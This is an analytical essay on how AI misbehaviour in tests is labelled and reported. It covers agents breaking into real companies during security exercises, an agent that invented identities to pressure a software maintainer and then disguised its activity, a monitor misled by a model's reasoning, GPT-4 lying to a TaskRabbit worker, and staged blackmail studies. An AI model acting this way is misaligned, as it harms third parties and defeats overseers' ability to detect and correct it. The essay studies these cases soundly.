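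Meta had already confirmed that its model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Meta attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

Google may be right about misalignment, but a model stopping once is weak evidence. Anthropic's research model also stopped when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays. Until someone reruns the Gemini cases in the same way, it is hard to know whether Gemini would stop reliably or stopped by chance.

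"Unauthorised access" fits all of these cases, because it depends on whether the owner had agreed, not on what the model thought. "Hacked" is fair in everyday speech. A criminal charge would be harder to support, even against a human. In Britain, the basic hacking offence applies only to someone who knows that the access is unauthorised, and in 75% of the cases where Anthropic asked, Opus 4.7 answered that the access was authorised.

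When Anthropic then asked who had given permission, Opus 4.7 admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. Replays suggest that permission was what mattered. More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the system from about 69% to 23%.

The nearest human equivalent is probably a bailiff who clears out the wrong house. He knows the house is real and assumes his warrant covers it, but he could easily have caught the mistake by checking the address. We would call that wrongful entry rather than burglary, and the householder would complain to the firm that sent him.

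Complaints about the Claude incidents belong with Irregular and Anthropic. Irregular's exercises had an open connection, and neither company checked for one or watched the runs closely enough to notice. TechSpot quotes Anthropic's admission of a "failure of operational security". Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without them, partly because its employees found that one more usable. It now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

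A court that asked about reasonable care, as Ayres and Balkin recommend, could examine all of these decisions without determining what the model believed. The models reached real companies because of the configuration error, but that error doesn't excuse the training.

### An agent that lied to real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more troubling case in July 2026. To measure what the models could do, it had given agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

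Anthropic's finding of no concealment therefore covers only its own four incidents, not the whole summer. "Attempted" also fits better here than in most of the simulated cases, because the maintainer existed, the code was malicious, and the attempt failed when a human reviewer refused to approve the code. AISI (2026) later concluded that no real-world harm was caused, though people did spend time dealing with someone who didn't exist.

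The set-up gave seven models the opportunity to attack real targets, but it can't alone explain why some went out of bounds more often than others. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets, and in some runs a faulty prompt had also ruled out the intended solution. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. Some of those five may have been less capable.

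In August AISI could not tell how far the agent had believed it was in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the evaluation in a simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model has written that nothing is real.

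A model's own commentary can sway whoever classifies an incident. The Anthropic monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1% of the actions when the model's reasoning was included, and about half when it was removed. A person classifying incidents could reduce this influence by judging the actions before reading the model's explanation.

### The attack on a maintainer

The agent that attacked matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 was operating outside a test. A post under its name criticised his character and motives. The harm was modest compared with a stolen database, but it affected a person whom employers and strangers can look up by name.

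It is less certain who was behind the attack. The agent's anonymous operator later said they had not told it to write the post, but outsiders cannot fully check that. The operator might have ordered the attack, or written it themselves and posted it from the agent's account. Even if the operator was telling the truth, they had given the agent a personality that encouraged strong opinions and discouraged backing down, so the attack did not come wholly from the model.

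In each of these cases, it is true that an AI agent's account published an attack on a maintainer who had rejected its code. Saying that the agent took revenge would be accurate in at most one of them, and would also require evidence of a motive. A complete log of the operator's messages and the agent's tool calls would mostly settle which case occurred. In the meantime, Shambaugh has a fair complaint against the operator, who chose to let an agent post publicly about people with little supervision.

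### Predicting conduct outside the test

Most simulated acts harm nobody, so people usually report them as a warning of what the same model might do elsewhere. Psychologists check this kind of claim by comparing test scores with a separately measured outcome. A test has criterion validity if the two correlate, and predictive validity if the outcome comes later. For example, a university can compare students' entrance exam scores with their marks a year after they arrive. The exam might predict marks well without measuring intelligence, so predictive validity is different from construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

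A proper check of a blackmail test would look something like this:

1. Test a dozen or more models before release, and fix the scoring rule and the scores in advance.
2. Define the matching conduct in ordinary use, for instance any threat to reveal private information in order to get something.
3. Search the records of ordinary use for that conduct, with coders who don't know the test scores.
4. Count the opportunities as well as the acts, so that a model with dull work doesn't look virtuous.
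5. See whether the test scores predict the real rates better than something simpler, such as how capable each model is.

The third step takes a lot of work. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training for incidents like its first three, after an earlier, narrower search had missed the fourth. Outsiders depend on what companies choose to look for and disclose. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the only labs that hadn't yet reported a lapse, but its break-ins had happened four months earlier.

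The fourth step matters because a staged test measures only one part of the real rate:

expected acts = number of tasks × share of tasks that offer the opportunity × rate at which the model takes it

Suppose a model blackmails people in half of the staged runs. If one office task in ten million gives it a secret, a threat and no other way out, a billion tasks would produce about 50 cases of blackmail. If only one task in ten billion does, there would probably be none. The test result is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to work out how often the situation arises in real use.

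### How far a rate depends on its setting

The last term in that formula isn't fixed either. In Emergence World, the violation rate of Grok's characters fell from 4.6% in the all-Grok town to 0.4% in the mixed town. Better-behaved neighbours may have had a good influence, but other things changed too. In the mixed town, Gemini played Anchor and Flora, two of the characters whose instructions most encouraged conflict, while Grok played them in the all-Grok town. The mixed town also had a different history, and three of its residents survived to the end. A fairer comparison would follow the same characters, with the same model, in both kinds of town.

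Tests of a single model can be just as sensitive. Anthropic ran eight Claude models through two new sets of simulated scenarios. It counted severely harmful actions in the first set, which was based on the capture-the-flag incidents, and attempts to break out of a restricted environment in the second.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
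| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The correlation between the models' rankings on the two measures is exactly zero. Eight models are too few to prove that the measures are unrelated, but a reader could not have predicted from the first column alone that Mythos 5.1 would come out best in the second. Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt a breakout, but by the company's own figures that was Sonnet 4.6.

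The 82% is also well above the 21% in AISI's evaluation, where Mythos 5 went out of bounds on the real internet in nine of 43 runs, though the two figures come from different exercises and count different things. Anthropic warns that its own rates are probably inflated because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did behave worst of the Claude models in the simulation, but Anthropic built the simulation after the incidents, so this result was not a prediction.

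Anthropic's actual predictions were worse. Its pre-release tests had found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and had shown no sign of misconduct this severe. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. This is only one case for judging how well the tests predict behavior, but they clearly failed in it.

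The models' suspicions make the newer results harder to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the simulation may have overstated what they would do to real people. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI could not rule out that newer models behaved better because they recognised an evaluation, in which case the tests understate the danger. Both could be true, since a model may be less careful when it concludes that nobody can get hurt and more careful when it concludes that it is being evaluated.

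### What a staged test is good for

There is a strong case that contrived scenarios reveal almost nothing about how often a model would cause harm outside the test. Their designers choose the pressure on the model, remove its alternatives and often keep adjusting the scenario until the model does something harmful. A rate of 96% in such a scenario therefore reflects the design of the scenario at least as much as the model's tendencies.

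Crash tests are contrived too, but they are still useful. Engineers drive a car into a barrier at a set speed, which shows how the car crumples but not how often its owner will hit a wall. Similarly, one well-checked run in which a model lies to get its way is enough to refute the claim that it never would, and an engineer can add a safeguard in response. Crash tests do have stronger evidence behind them than the AI tests, because researchers have compared crash-test ratings with deaths on real roads and found that the better-rated cars do protect their drivers.

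Staged tests have given some early warning. The 2025 blackmail study described agents that put pressure on a person who stood in their way, and in 2026 a maintainer and AISI each reported similar behavior outside a simulation. This is encouraging for test designers, but warnings that came true are easier to remember than those that didn't. A fair judgment of the tests would require listing all the alarming results from 2025 and counting how many had a real counterpart. The list would include the lethal server room scenario, which still has no reported counterpart.

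A clean result deserves as much caution as an alarming one. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent runs, its true failure rate in that setting could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After a thousand clean runs, the rate could still be about three in a thousand, which is a lot for an agent that does millions of tasks. This bound applies only to the kinds of situations that were tested.

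Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs in a scenario designed to provoke one. It would be inaccurate to say that the model "attacks people 82% of the time." The test result is reason enough to keep it away from an open internet connection, even without knowing how often it would act this way outside the test.

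## How the labels reach the press and what readers take from them

Most people who know about the simulated towns learned of them from a news story, often one based on another news story. A retelling can leave out facts that a reader needs to judge the label and add claims that nobody tested, as retellings of the first punch in the Grok town did.

### How a punch became part of an extinction

At 18:25 on the first day, Blackbox used the `punch_agent` command on Anchor, with the message "Pay for that." If the call succeeded, Akkil and colleagues counted it as a crime. It would then be among the 183 crimes in the company's blog post, a total Angelo rounded to 180 for Fortune's headline on 28 May 2026. NDTV's *What Happens When AI Runs Society?* retold the story from Fortune, and Live Science covered it in September. In November, Yetman (2026) covered it for the website Sciencing in *Researchers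 Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* and drew conclusions about commercial AI models in general.

| Stage | Wording | Lost | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Blackbox calls `punch_agent` on Anchor | | |
| Crime count | A "criminal" action | Who hit whom, and what their instructions were | An offence |
| Company blog post | "Grok 4.1 Fast reached 183 crimes" | The definition of a crime | A product as the culprit |
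| Angelo | Grok "committed 180 crimes and went extinct" | The arson command, the repeated runs and the company's caveat about causes | Extinction |
| NDTV | Grok was "committing extinction" | The fact that extinction was something that happened to the characters | A "digital armageddon" |
| Live Science | Agents "resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive" | The differences between the models | A motive |
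| Yetman | Models committed "crimes" to "achieve their end goal" | The fact that the town had no overall goal | A prediction about other rules |

The company made the first big change itself when, in its blog post, it replaced the characters' names from the log with the name of the product, Grok 4.1 Fast. Fortune was following that post.

On other points, Akkil and colleagues were more careful in their blog post than the reporters were. They explained that the agents' tools included "normally inappropriate actions such as arson". They also said that they had run each town several times, that the numbers varied, and that they weren't making causal claims about the models. Angelo leaves out all of this. The Fortune story mentions more than 120 tools, but describes them as ways to communicate, vote, manage resources and plan. A reader could easily suppose that the agents had no tool for arson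 and had worked out for themselves how to burn down a building.

A news story can mention the arson command in very little space. The security company Malwarebytes explained in one sentence that the researchers had forbidden theft and violence but supplied the tools for them. Felton also mentions the tools in *Elon Musk's Grok Ran A Simulated World* and stresses that the agents "are not thinking". But the article's headline contains the phrase "Extremely Violent Crime Spree", and many people who share a story read only the headline.

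Reporters covered the wording of the prompt less well than the list of tools. Angelo, ThePrint and Desmarais (2026), in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, all report that the agents had rules against such acts, but none mentions that the prompt also listed punching among the ways to gain influence. The paper containing the prompts came out in June, after the first stories, which partly excuses the early reporters. Yetman links to the paper but still describes the agents' task as gathering energy without breaking the rules, although the prompt told them to "live, explore, thrive".

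The coverage also left out the fact that the results came from a single run. ThePrint reports 204 crimes in the Grok town instead of 183. That figure might come from another run or a different counting rule, but the article doesn't explain it. Readers who knew that the numbers varied between runs would be less surprised by the discrepancy and would probably trust both figures less.

### Did the crimes cause the extinction?

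Angelo's headline puts 180 crimes and an extinction in the same sentence, which suggests that the crimes led to the deaths. The other towns give little support for this. No agents died in the Gemini town, which had the most crimes, and all the agents died in the GPT-5-mini town even though there were almost no crimes there.

Thefts may have hastened some of the Grok deaths by leaving victims without credits to recharge, but Akkil and colleagues don't publish a cause of death for each character. Until they do, headline writers can report that there were thefts and deaths, but not that the thefts caused the deaths. A careful writer would put the two facts in separate sentences.

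Other outlets went further. A public list of press clippings on Emergence World includes the headlines "Grok killed a whole town in 4 days" and "Elon Musk's Grok destroyed the world after just four days". Both headlines present the characters that died as Grok's victims, although Grok was playing all ten of them.

The same list shows that how a town ended can matter more to the press than how many crimes it had. Many of the headlines single out Grok, but none singles out Gemini, whose town had the most crimes. Elon Musk's name probably also drew attention to Grok, since NDTV and Felton both have it in their headlines. The French site IT Social was unusual in mentioning both towns that died out, with "deux extinctions" ("two extinctions") in its headline.

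### Which words came from the researchers

Some of the reporters' vocabulary came from the blog post, which used "crimes", "violent", "peaceful" and "voluntary self-termination", and called Mira "her". One of the researchers, Deepak Akkil, used similar language in an interview for Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026). Describing how behaviour spreads between agents, Akkil said, "If somebody commits a crime, that cascades as well."

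"Extinct" is harder to trace. It doesn't appear in the blog post, which describes the Grok agents' world as ending and the GPT-5-mini agents as "perishing". But the paper uses the word several times, for instance when explaining why a chart omits "extinct worlds". Angelo may have chosen it independently or heard it from the company. By June it had also appeared in an incident register, in the OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026).

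The press added some words of its own. Shaastra wrote that the agents had been "given free will". Desmarais wrote that seven agents "passed away", a phrase people normally use to spare the feelings of the bereaved. By 15 May, the Brazilian site Olhar Digital had used "digital suicide" in a headline, in quotation marks. ThePrint dropped the quotation marks and wrote of agents, in the plural, who "kill themselves", although only one character is known to have voted for its own removal. ThePrint also has a section headed "Love, murder and death", although the closest thing to murder in it is the vote to remove Mira.

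Motives are the most serious addition, because they change what a reader will expect an agent to do next. Live Science's "to survive" fits some thefts, since stolen credits can buy energy, but it doesn't fit most of the crimes counted. Verdict reported 111 arsons and 507 "physical conflicts" in the Gemini town. If those figures belong to the same total of 683, at most 65 of the crimes, or about a tenth, could have been thefts. "Self-destruction to survive" makes no sense, because a character can't stay alive by voting for its own deletion.

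Live Science also reports that the researchers said the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had "ample time to evolve distinct personality traits". The Grok town doesn't fit that explanation well, because the first punch came within hours of the start and five characters had broken the rules by the end of the first day. The prompt also gave each character a list of personality traits, so at least some of the traits that seemed to evolve may have been assigned.

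Most retellings leave out Emergence AI's interest in the results. An exception is Verdict, which notes that the company builds agents for businesses and quotes its chief executive, Satya Nitta, calling reliance on language models alone "a fundamentally flawed approach". Nitta recommends adding a separate safety layer that uses mathematical proof, and a study in which ordinary safeguards fail dramatically helps him argue for it. Readers would want to know about this interest, as they would about the funding of a drug trial, even though it doesn't make the results wrong.

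### The drone that never flew

A widely repeated story from 2023 was not based on any log. That May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that had learned in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. It scored points for each site, but a human operator sometimes told it not to fire. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. He said that when its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using to stop it.

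The society published a summary of the talk, and within days news outlets around the world reported that an AI drone had killed its operator in a test. Some headlines included the word "simulation", but some readers missed it. The Air Force then denied running any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

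Hamilton has a point that the outcome is plausible. If a program earns points only for destroying targets, removing a person who keeps getting in the way can raise its score. Researchers have recorded many simpler programs similarly exploiting badly designed scoring rules. But a thought experiment can't show that something happened, or how often it would.

The drone story also shows that "in a simulation" is too vague to qualify a claim adequately. The phrase can refer to a recorded computer run, a staged exercise with people playing parts, or a thought experiment. A reporter could have caught the mistake by asking what software was used, when the run took place and how many times it had happened.

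### The worker who asked whether GPT-4 was a robot

OpenAI published the other well-known story in its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had been testing whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without help. At one point GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

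In many retellings, GPT-4 hired and tricked a human on its own initiative. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went through the testers' fuller account in 2023 and found much more human help than the popular version implied. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, people had operated the web browser for the model, and the testers had prompted it to write down its reasoning. The retellings also usually left out the overall finding that the model had been ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself.

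Leaving out the human help makes "GPT-4 hired a worker" misleading, because people did much of the hiring. The omission matters far less for "GPT-4 told a worker a lie", because the model came up with the excuse. The worker was also real, so "deceived" fits better here than in most of the simulated cases. A fair one-sentence version would be "With researchers operating the browser, GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker that it was visually impaired."

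### What wording does to readers

Changing a few words won't stop people from seeing motives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's classic film of moving geometric shapes, in which viewers saw pursuit, fear and escape. Some readers will likewise see anger in even a very plain account of ten characters punching each other.

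The same review suggests that grammar adds to the effect. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as an intentional speaker. "Grok committed 180 crimes" does something similar with a stronger verb, since people commit crimes, errors and sins.

Headlines seem especially prone to this. In *AnthroScore* (2024), Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how human a text makes a technology sound. They hid the technology's name and had a language model estimate whether a word like "she" or "it" would fit better in the gap. By this measure, news headlines made technology sound more human than the research papers they reported on did. The measure doesn't show whether a particular phrase is justified, but the result suggests that the changes to the Emergence World story are part of a wider pattern.

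Experiments on what such language does to readers have mixed results:

- **General terms.** Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) described the same decision-making systems to people as "algorithms", "artificial intelligence", "computer programs" and so on. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the choice of term changed how complex the systems seemed and how people evaluated them, including how far they trusted them.
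- **Trust.** Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024) gave 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some in human-like language and some without it. The human-like versions didn't earn more trust overall. The kind of product, combined with the kind of human-like language, mattered more.
- **Credit.** Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2020) studied a portrait that artists had made with an AI program. Describing the program as an agent instead of a tool led people to give it more of the responsibility and the human artist less.
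- **Blame.** In experiments by Minjoo Joo (2024), people blamed an AI system more for a moral wrong when they saw it as having a more human-like mind. There was also some sign that they blamed the company less.

Human-like features can also reduce blame. Adam Waytz and colleagues (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Those whose self-driving car had a name, a gender and a voice trusted it more than those whose self-driving car had none of these. They also blamed it less for a crash that another driver had caused. This may differ from Joo's result because of who was at fault. People may blame a human-like machine less when someone else causes the harm, but more when the machine itself seems to have done wrong.

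Joo's result is the most relevant to the break-ins during security tests. If "Claude hacked a company" leads readers to blame Claude, they may spend less time asking why Irregular's exercise had an open internet connection, which would benefit the companies involved, whether or not anyone intended it.

None of these experiments varied whether a simulated act carried a label such as "crime", "arson" or "suicide", so they give only indirect evidence about such labels. A direct test would cost little. Researchers could show randomly chosen groups the same short account of the Grok town under different headlines, then ask whether any person had lost property, whether Grok's customers were at risk, and who was responsible. They would need about 400 people per headline to detect a fairly small difference between two headlines (a fifth of a standard deviation). They should also ask again a week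 later, because readers may remember the fires but forget that they were simulated.

### Do frightening stories crowd out present harms?

Critics often argue that dramatic AI stories distract the public from existing problems, such as biased decisions and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits.

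The catastrophic headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. People seem able to worry about both, at least in the short term.

This is good evidence against one common objection to vivid headlines, but it has limits. The survey measured people's worry after they read a few headlines. It didn't measure the effects of months of coverage, or what newspapers print and parliaments debate. An editor with space for one AI story still has to choose which one to run. The headlines in the study also concerned threats to humanity, while the Emergence World stories concern punches and fires in a simulated town, which some readers may find more funny than frightening.

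### The case for vivid words

"Blackmail" is a useful word because everyone understands it. A reader who learns that a model blackmailed a fictional executive knows at once that there was a secret, a threat and a demand. "The model produced a coercive message" is longer and less clear. People also talk about stealing and killing in video games without confusing anyone, so a label doesn't always mislead.

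Technical language can also mislead. In July's tests, an agent invented people to pressure a real software maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute classed this as an action outside the permitted scope, a description that could also apply to opening the wrong folder. When there is a real victim, a vivid word may give readers a more accurate idea of what happened than a technical one.

Vivid words also attract attention, which can lead companies to fix problems. Anthropic's blackmail result made headlines in 2025, and the company later sharply reduced the blackmail rate. Nobody can show that the headlines caused the reduction, since Anthropic had found the problem itself. But a company has more reason to fix a problem, and to report the fix, when its customers have heard of it.

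Press attention may go to the wrong behaviour, because a burning town hall makes a more dramatic story than lies to neighbours. Angelo's headline called Claude "the safest", which the crime count supports, but the later paper found more confirmed deceptions in the Claude town than in any other. Someone choosing an AI system to handle invoices should probably care more about lies over money than about simulated punches.

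Summerfield and colleagues add that research on AI scheming reaches the public "often in lurid terms" and could have a large influence on policy, so its claims need to be defensible. Because of the Air Force drone story, anyone who wants to dismiss a well-documented test can now suggest that it was probably invented too.

On balance, vivid words are worth keeping when the writer can say who was affected and how. For simulated acts, the word "simulated" should appear right beside the label, so that a reader who remembers one is more likely to remember the other. "Simulated arson" is still a striking phrase, and other headlines are more likely to repeat it than a caveat in the fifth paragraph.

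### One headline, three claims

Fortune's headline could be rewritten to make a weaker or a stronger claim, and each version needs different evidence.

| Headline | Evidence it needs | Is there enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "Characters run by Grok fought, stole and set fires in a simulated town" | The log, with a definition of each act | Yes, for the published run |
| "Grok breaks rules more readily than Claude in simulated towns" | Results from several runs of each town, with different casts and prompts, adjusted for how long the characters lasted | Not yet |
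| "Grok would turn to crime if companies left it unsupervised" | Proof that results in the towns predict conduct in real work, and records of how often Grok agents had the chance to do harm and took it | No |

The first headline keeps its strong verbs, but readers can see where the events took place and who took part. The second would need the totals from the company's other runs and an explanation of why Grok's characters behaved so much better in the mixed town. A reporter who wants to use it should ask the company for those runs and find out whether anyone has tried different roles.

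The third headline is a prediction, and more runs of the same simulated town wouldn't establish it. Yetman similarly goes beyond the results by suggesting that models which broke the town's rules might also ignore limits on pornography or on helping users break the law. That might be true, but testers can check it directly by giving the models such requests.

Angelo's original falls between the first two versions because it describes one run but also ranks Claude as the safest. It has 23 words and the first rewrite has 13, which leaves room to add that all ten characters were dead within four days.

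## How incident registers and laws use the labels

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, runs a public monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents and hazards. Its two entries on Emergence World, based on news stories about the simulated towns, both class the simulation as an incident, a category reserved for actual harm. Lawmakers have been more careful with crime words, although their definitions leave some hard questions unanswered.

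### One simulation, two incidents

The OECD monitor's May 2026 entry describes arson, theft, violence and self-deletion. According to its explanation, these acts harmed "virtual communities and property", and the experiment demonstrated "real realized harm". The entry lists the harm type as "Other".

The OECD monitor's June entry on the Grok town's collapse lists the harm type as "Physical (death)", though no person died, and the industry as "Real estate". It credits Claude and Gemini with having "maintained order", but the Gemini town had the most recorded crimes of the five towns. The claim makes sense only if order means survival, since all ten Gemini characters survived to the end.

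Both pages mark the explanation as AI-generated, and a notice warns readers not to report the information as the official view of the OECD or its members. The statement "The OECD found that Grok caused deaths" would be wrong about both the deaths and the source of the finding.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how such entries are created. Software clusters news articles on the same event. A small language model filters out the irrelevant ones, and a larger model determines whether the rest are incidents or hazards. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the title, summary and harm type from three of the articles. The OECD doesn't independently check what the articles report, and the process doesn't require anyone to read the original study.

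The method probably also explains why one simulation, Emergence World, became two incidents. The simulation was in the news for months, but the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

### Applying the OECD's own definitions

The definitions come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A coder can go through the definitions in order:

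1. Was an AI system involved? Yes. The OECD's definition of an AI system mentions outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments", but that phrase describes what a system can affect. It doesn't turn the inhabitants of a virtual environment into possible victims.
2. Did a person or group suffer injury or harm to health? No.
3. Did anything disrupt critical infrastructure? No. The simulated town hall provides no service to anyone outside the program.
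4. Did anyone violate human rights, or break a law that protects fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights? Nothing in the reports suggests it.
5. Was there harm to property, communities or the environment? The May entry depends on this one. But Perset and Aranda explain that "community" refers to people who live in the same place or have something in common. The burned buildings were data that belonged to Emergence AI and behaved as its designers intended. Financial loss to a company counts as harm to property, but the company's computing bill was the planned cost of its study.
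6. Could the event plausibly lead to any of these harms? There is a reasonable case that it could. A model that takes a neighbour's credits when it runs short might do something similar with access to a real account.

The result is one hazard, with financial loss as the most plausible harm. The last step is the weakest because almost any study of a misbehaving model could meet the "plausibly" standard. A stricter coder might choose "complementary information", another category in the monitor's 2026 entries.

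The June entry also cites Grok's earlier real-world misuse, involving hate speech and non-consensual images, as a reason to call the simulation an incident. The simulation didn't cause those harms, so they belong in separate entries.

### What the monitor did with other tests

The OECD monitor's models classified three comparable cases correctly. *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) covers the staged blackmail and shutdown tests. *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026) covers a study in which models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) covers simulations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed and cheated under pressure. According to the explanation in each case, no direct or real-world harm had occurred.

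| Entry | What happened in the test | Class | Harm type |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Blackmail threats and resistance to shutdown | Hazard | Psychological, reputational, rights, public interest |
| February 2026 | Nuclear strikes | Hazard | Physical (death) |
| April 2026 | Blackmail, deception and cheating | Hazard | None given |
| May 2026 | Arson, theft, assault and self-deletion | Incident | Other |
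| June 2026 | The death of every character in the Grok town | Incident | Physical (death) |

The labels class a simulated nuclear war as a warning and a simulated fire as actual harm. Neither the severity of the story nor the definitions can explain the difference. The wording of the news coverage that the models work from may have played a part, but nobody has tested this.

The nuclear entry also shows that the tag "Physical (death)" can refer to a death that might happen. This causes little confusion when the entry is a hazard, but readers of an incident entry will assume that somebody died. Searching the incident entries for phrases such as "within the simulation" or "even if virtual" is a quick way to find similar mistakes. Both Emergence World explanations contain some form of these phrases.

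### How much two wrong entries matter

Mistaken entries hardly affect the total in the OECD's monitor, which grows by more than 3,600 a year even at the lower of the two rates the OECD gives, about ten a day. They matter more in a narrow search. If an analyst looks for deaths caused by autonomous agents and finds four entries, a single mistaken entry makes up a quarter of the evidence.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. As its title makes clear, it counts what the media report, which is a sensible limit. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) takes a surge in harmful incidents as a sign that current ways of preventing harm may be falling short. That inference is reasonable only if the events counted were harmful. If some were tests, the rise might only reflect more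 testing.

### How the AI Incident Database treats tests

The AI Incident Database, a separate public archive, relies on human editors, whose rules appear in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The guide defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important role. It defines an "issue" as an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

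Editors normally don't count model errors that stay inside testing, or attack demonstrations that harm nobody, as incidents. An explanatory page of the AI Incident Database gives the example of researchers who altered a street sign to fool image-recognition software, which was not an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. By the same reasoning, the fires in Emergence World would count as an issue at most.

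The cybersecurity tests were different because they reached real companies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) covers the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 got into one company's systems. It lists Anthropic and Irregular among those who deployed the model and the affected companies among those harmed. The title says the model "Reportedly Compromised" the company's infrastructure, which describes the act and its source but not a motive.

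Counting incidents in a register can mislead, even when the entries are careful. Incident 1627 counts as one incident but covers four runs and has 16 news stories and other reports attached. It is dated 30 July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, because the company hadn't published the actual dates. Some of the break-ins went back to April, so a graph by month would show a false cluster in July.

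Reports in the database are source documents, which are easy to mistake for incidents. The database holds HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025) as report 5267, but that doesn't mean an editor judged the staged blackmail to be an incident.

The rule on near harm is useful for tests that go wrong. It requires that a chain of events could readily have caused harm, and that something independent of the system stopped it. The UK AI Security Institute's agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public project seems to qualify, because the project was real and a human reviewer rejected the code. The library fire in Emergence World doesn't qualify, because nobody was in danger and there was no harm for an outside intervention to prevent.

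### Should a register include tests at all?

Other industries share information without waiting for harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point to international health rules under which countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues applied their own reporting criteria to ten AI cases. They argue that rules based on confirmed harm can fail when a developer sees its model do something dangerous but can't see what happens afterwards.

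Tests are also worth recording because they can give early warning of real incidents. The staged blackmail study, for example, showed the kind of pressure that an agent later put on the matplotlib maintainer.

The argument against counting simulated threats as incidents is that the total would depend on how many tests people run. The developer that tested and published the most would look the most dangerous, which would give it a reason to do less of both. Atherton and McGregor already warn against treating incident counts as safety rates without knowing how much people use each system.

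People who want simulated incidents in the register and people who want them left out would use it for different purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses of incident information, including finding new risks and estimating risks for insurance policies. A researcher looking for new risks wants to see the tests, but an insurer setting a premium needs data on actual losses, and simulated ones would distort the estimate.

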